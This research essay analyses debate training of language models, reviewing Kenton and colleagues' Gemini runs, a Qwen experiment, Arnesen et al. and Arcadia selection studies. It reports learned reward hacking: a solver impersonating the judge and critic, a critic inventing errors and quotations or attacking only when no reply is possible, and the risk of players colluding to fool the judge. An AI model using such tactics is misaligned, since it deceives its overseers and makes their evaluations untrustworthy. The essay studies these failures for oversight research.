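Judges may also penalise caveats directly. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people more readily approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. An expert who says "probably" when the evidence is mixed could lose to an advocate who says "certainly", even if both give the same answer and the judge knows it is right.

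Researchers could measure this penalty by giving a judge pairs of correct answers that differ only in whether they include accurate caveats. They would also need pairs in which the caveats are irrelevant, since a good judge should mark down answers that include those. If the judge also gave lower scores to answers with accurate caveats, training on its verdicts would teach an expert to leave them out.

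## Does the starting character still matter after debate training?

Most of the evidence about debate judges comes from models not trained to debate. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. The model played both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, on competition mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than Alice could at the start, but Alice soon overtook it.

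The judge read the solution and the critique and decided whether Alice's final answer was right. Kenton and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each exchange and averaged the verdicts. If six of the eight favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Both players could reason privately first, but Bob lost reward if his visible critique exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy, and used them as the reward in only one comparison run.

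| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge who has read Bob's critique | 74.7 | Accuracy held steady |
| Correct answers | 77.3 | Accuracy levelled off |

Bob's critiques closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. A gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues care more about the last column. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy stays at its peak is much safer to use.

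However, some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Training Alice with the judge alone at the lower rate would show how much of the stability this explains.

Without a critic, Alice learned to fill her solutions with comments in the voices of the judge and of Bob, who wasn't taking part. In one late solution she arrived at a wrong answer and added "Bob can't find flaws", along with several lines of approval from an imaginary judge. The rate of impersonation reached about 90% when training was 30% complete, and almost 100% by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the real judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

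Typical experts and advocates don't use this trick. The closest thing in human writing may be an advertisement with invented testimonials, or reward training may have found a weakness specific to language-model judges. Nobody would have predicted the trick by estimating how often the starting model wrote as a debater or a mathematician. When Bob was present, Alice did not develop the impersonation, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

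### From conceding to attacking

In three of the four main debate runs, Bob had the "Honest Broker" prompt, with a different word limit each time. In the fourth, his prompt was to find the strongest evidence against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and Kenton and colleagues report that the two prompts led to the same behaviour. Bob either pointed to steps Alice had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

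Bob's reward explains this. When Alice is right, Bob can expect almost no reward for agreeing, while a quibble that sways one verdict in eight gets him 0.125 on average. Whether her solution is right or wrong, agreeing never gets him more reward than disputing it.

When Alice is wrong, an expert and an advocate would both object, so only her correct solutions distinguish the two. In one late transcript, Alice minimises an expression using a value the variables can't produce. Bob identifies the mistake and the judge rules against her. In another late transcript, she correctly solves a problem about logarithms, and Bob accuses her of contradicting herself over a special case she had handled properly. The judge works through the algebra and rejects the objection.

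In both transcripts Bob announces a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from his prompt, so the prompt still had some influence more than halfway through training. But he had stopped following the instruction that lowered his reward.

Bob can probably recognise the correct solutions he attacks. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used the correct answers to reward Bob for classifying her solutions as right or wrong, which he learned to do reasonably well. They also tried rewarding him when the judge reached the right verdict. This would suit an expert critic because it also rewards confirming correct solutions, but Bob made slow progress. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. If so, a reward that favours the expert won't help much until the judge responds to honest criticism.

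When the researchers matched earlier and later versions of each player against each other, Bob seemed to stop improving after roughly a quarter of training and Alice after about 40%.

### Which instructions survived training

Kenton and colleagues also ran debates with the prompts that told Alice to give a wrong answer and Bob to bring about the wrong verdict. They tested the misleading Bob only with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words.

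| Instruction | Effect on the player's reward | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: give a wrong answer | Usually lowered it | She solved problems correctly |
| Bob: confirm correct solutions | Lowered it | He rarely conceded |
| Bob: invent errors in correct solutions | Raised it when the judge believed him | He kept inventing errors |

Alice stopped following her instruction after about 20% of the training steps, and her accuracy then peaked at about the usual level. The researchers think disregarding the instruction was the easier way to win. Hiding a subtle mistake from a judge takes more skill than solving the problem, and at first she often jumped to an answer that her working didn't support.

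The misleading Bob had no such reason to change. His prompt also told him to defend Alice's wrong solutions, which would have lowered his reward, but the researchers' account of his behaviour late in training mentions only fabricated errors and bluffs. Training seems to have kept the part of the instruction that increased his reward.

With the weakened judge, Bob came to rely on bluffs even when he had an ordinary prompt that didn't tell him to mislead. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Whether the judge could catch his bluffs seems to have mattered more than his prompt.

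Surprisingly, the misleading Bob made the judge's verdicts worse but hardly affected how accurate Alice became. One possible reason is that his bluffs lowered the rewards for all her solutions about equally. Suppose correct solutions earn 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.6 without the bluffs, and 0.5 and 0.2 with them. Correct solutions still earn 0.3 more, so training still moves Alice toward them. A dishonest critic would seriously harm the solver's training only if its attacks lowered the rewards for correct solutions more than for incorrect ones.

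### Harsher critics in a second experiment

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same kind of game on easier mathematics problems. There, too, the solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with unfounded attacks.

The Qwen critic's attacks were harsher than Bob's. It repeatedly used emotive language to condemn correct solutions as incomplete or inadequate, and the judge rejected more and more of these correct solutions. In the version with four turns, the critic learned to agree with the solution first, then attack it in the last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. A more capable judge slowed this change but did not stop it. These results come from one run of each version, so they are better evidence that such critics can emerge than of how often they do.

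The Qwen critic had 768 tokens per turn, several times Bob's limit. When Kenton and colleagues tried debates without a word limit, Bob's critiques also grew long and he won on almost every problem. They report in a blog post that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A word limit worked for them, but some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

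The Qwen solver kept improving despite its critic's behaviour, whereas Alice did not when there were no word limits. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training. A judge's mistakes do less harm to a solver that is usually right from the start.

### Initialisation and the rules of the game

The researchers who ran the Qwen experiment divide the choices in debate training into initialisation and rules. Initialisation covers the model's starting weights and the debaters' prompts. The rules cover the order of speeches, what each player gets to read and how the judge decides. They think the rules determine what the possible outcomes look like, and initialisation affects which of those outcomes training reaches. They suspect that this effect may disappear with longer training, although they expect it to matter in small experiments.

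They offer this as a loose way of thinking about debate, and their experiment did not test it. They compared different judges and numbers of turns, but not different starting models. Their prompts also told both debaters to seek the truth, and they say someone still needs to try the experiment without that instruction. The instruction clearly did not prevent unfair criticism, but it may have delayed it or helped the solver.

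Even in theory, longer training doesn't always erase the effect of a character's starting weight. With a fixed KL penalty, the best solution still depends on the starting weights, and two characters that earn equal reward keep their starting ratio.

A game between two learning players can also have more than one stable outcome. In the earlier invented example, where an advocate solver can fool only an advocate critic, the critic's starting character would decide what the solver became. This is less likely under the rules that Kenton and colleagues used, because in their results Bob's reward pushed every critic towards attacking.

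Good rules don't guarantee the intended outcome either. Guan and Hou (2026) conclude in *When Debate Fails* that training can fail to reach an outcome that the incentives favour. They trained players in a more elaborate form of debate, in which a prover splits a claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives each a probability. The rules reward honest provers in theory, but in the experiments the players settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or told it nothing useful.

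They argue that the small size of their models does not fully explain the failure. This is hard to judge, because both players began as copies of a one-billion-parameter model and the prover received at most about 20 updates. A model that small may hardly ever produce the careful decomposition that the rules are meant to reward, in which case the failure would be due to the starting model after all.

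### Starting from debate transcripts

An older experiment changed the starting model. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then trained it on the verdicts of a judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had adjusted to give reliable probabilities. The debaters defended assigned answers to questions about a story, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted.

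After training, the model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. For comparison, the researchers trained consultants, who face no opponent. The consultants also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

The debaters and the consultants developed different habits, although both had first learned from debate transcripts. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted about 70% less, a barely significant change. Nearly all the quotations in the consultants' second speeches repeated those in their first. The debaters' win rates with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that training had tuned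 them to one particular judge.

This is good evidence that the rules matter. It is weaker evidence about the starting model, because Arnesen and colleagues did not train a second debater that had begun with, say, referee reports instead of debates. Quoting more isn't proof of an expert character either, since half the debaters were defending wrong answers. The opponent's rebuttals don't seem to have helped the judge much, since it was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read arguments for both sides from consultants who had never seen each other's speeches.

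The starting model probably kept considerable influence in this experiment. The penalty coefficient was 0.5, but the method multiplied the judge's confidence by 7 for debaters, so β in the KL formula was effectively about 0.07. At the optimum, if one speech raised the judge's confidence by ten percentage points more than another, training would multiply its probability relative to the other by only four.

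### Selecting from what the model already writes

If reward training mostly selected among a model's existing answers, it could be imitated without changing the model. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment tried this in 2026. For each of 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model then scored each pair of solution and critique for how likely the solution was to be right.

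The researchers then used these scores to simulate trained players. The simulated critic picks the most damaging of ten critiques, and the simulated solver picks the solution that best survives criticism. The researchers could strengthen either player separately by letting it choose from more attempts.

On the programming questions, a solver that chose solutions to please the judge won more often but became less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. But letting the critic choose its most damaging attempt made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of question. The researchers can't rule out a small effect, because their estimates become noisier as each player selects more strictly.

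The null result may be partly due to the prompt, which told the critic that it was "forbidden from conceding". Much of the change that Kenton and colleagues saw in Bob was a move from conceding to attacking, but the prompt in this experiment ruled out conceding from the start. The experiment did not test how its results depend on the prompts, so it can't show how selection would change a critic who starts out as a fair reviewer.

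In a follow-up comment, a researcher reports that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques made it much more useful, while choosing the harshest critique usually added little. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from critiques the starting model already writes.

On some questions a stronger critic did earn more reward, mainly when it could work out a case in which the program failed. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critique tested the formula on a small network and wrongly concluded that its answer, 6, was correct. The strongest critique, which left the solution with no chance of winning, said that the true value was 4. The formula is wrong there, but the true value is 5. Reaching the end of the first branch takes one step, and reaching the end of the other takes four more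 on average. The critique was selected despite its arithmetic error, and the judge did not object to the error.

Picking the best of ten attempts can make an answer at most ten times as likely. If Alice's impersonation of the judge had initially appeared in one solution in 10,000, selection could have raised that to about one in 1,000, whereas training put it in nearly every solution. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't spread a trick that works on one question to the others.

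Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that such tricks generalize easily. When they trained a solver on only a fifth of their problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

This may also explain why the two groups' results conflict. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, and concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. With more training, a solver can presumably learn the blind spots of a fixed critic just as it learns those of a fixed judge. The Arcadia researchers suggest that a stronger critic might start to help once the solver has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

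### What a change of prompt can test

Honest Bob and attacking Bob ended up alike, and deceptive Alice ended up solving problems. This could mean that incentives overwhelm the starting character, but all these players came from the same network with the same pretraining. A prompt changes how often the network writes as each character. It doesn't remove anything the network has learned about advocates and experts, so training can still draw on all of it.

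This matters because pretraining can have effects that don't show in a model's answers until reward training, as with the format that Zhao and colleagues doubled. Two networks trained on different amounts of advocacy might differ in the same hidden way, and no prompt given to just one of them could reveal the difference. Kenton and colleagues call their misleading prompts a relatively mild test and leave misbehaviour learned in training to future work.

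The two Bobs may also have started out fairly similar. Both prompts described a debate, and Kenton and colleagues don't report how often each Bob conceded at the beginning. Only one of the main runs used the attacking prompt, and the finding that both Bobs ended the same comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts.

Even a large starting difference could go unnoticed in such a reading. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest Bob at first concedes to 60% of correct solutions and attacking Bob to 10%. If attacking earns 0.125 more than conceding and β is 0.02, the KL formula divides the odds of conceding by about 500 for both. Honest Bob would then concede 0.3% of the time and attacking Bob 0.02%. Their odds of conceding would still differ by the original factor of 13.5, but anyone reading a few hundred transcripts would say that neither Bob concedes.

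The evidence for the power of incentives is strong where the reward consistently favours one behaviour, as it did for Bob, but weaker where the judge rewards two characters about equally. An honest solution written like a textbook and one written like a sales pitch might earn the same reward, and the style the model adopts could then depend on its starting weights. Mathematics problems with a single right answer show little of this difference, and accuracy scores would not measure it.

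The starting model may also influence which tricks a critic finds. Bob tended to quibble about the wording of problems, while the Qwen critic complained that proofs were incomplete. But the judges, problems and length limits also differed, and these could explain the contrast instead. To test whether the starting model matters, researchers could train one copy of a model on debate speeches and another on referee reports, then give both the same debate training.

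### One network in two roles

The same network became more accurate as Alice and more combative as Bob, so it makes little sense to ask whether debate training strengthened the advocate or the expert in the model as a whole. Even a single player could show both characters. When Kenton and colleagues let Alice rebut Bob before the weakened judge, her opening solution kept to the mathematics, but her rebuttal used bold and capital letters and accused him of misconduct.

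Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest Bob as part of the method, since they plan to use only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They admit that Bob fell short of this in practice, making demands in all caps and talking of irrefutable flaws.

But users of the trained model would also get the network that learned to play Bob. Habits learned in one role might spread, as they did in the models trained on insecure code. They did not spread when the prompts had asked for such code. By the same logic, the attacking prompt could be safer than the Honest Broker prompt, because a Bob told to attack is following instructions when he does so, whereas an Honest Broker earns reward for disobeying an instruction to be truthful. This is speculation, since the experiments measured mathematical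 accuracy and the judge's verdicts, not how the model behaves outside debates.

The method also depends on the starting character because debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try to win. Kenton and colleagues assume that training begins with models that are not so misaligned that they would cooperate to fool the judge. If Alice and Bob both wanted a wrong answer to stand, Bob could keep quiet. He would lose reward, which should discourage his silence, but training can reinforce objections only if he sometimes makes them.
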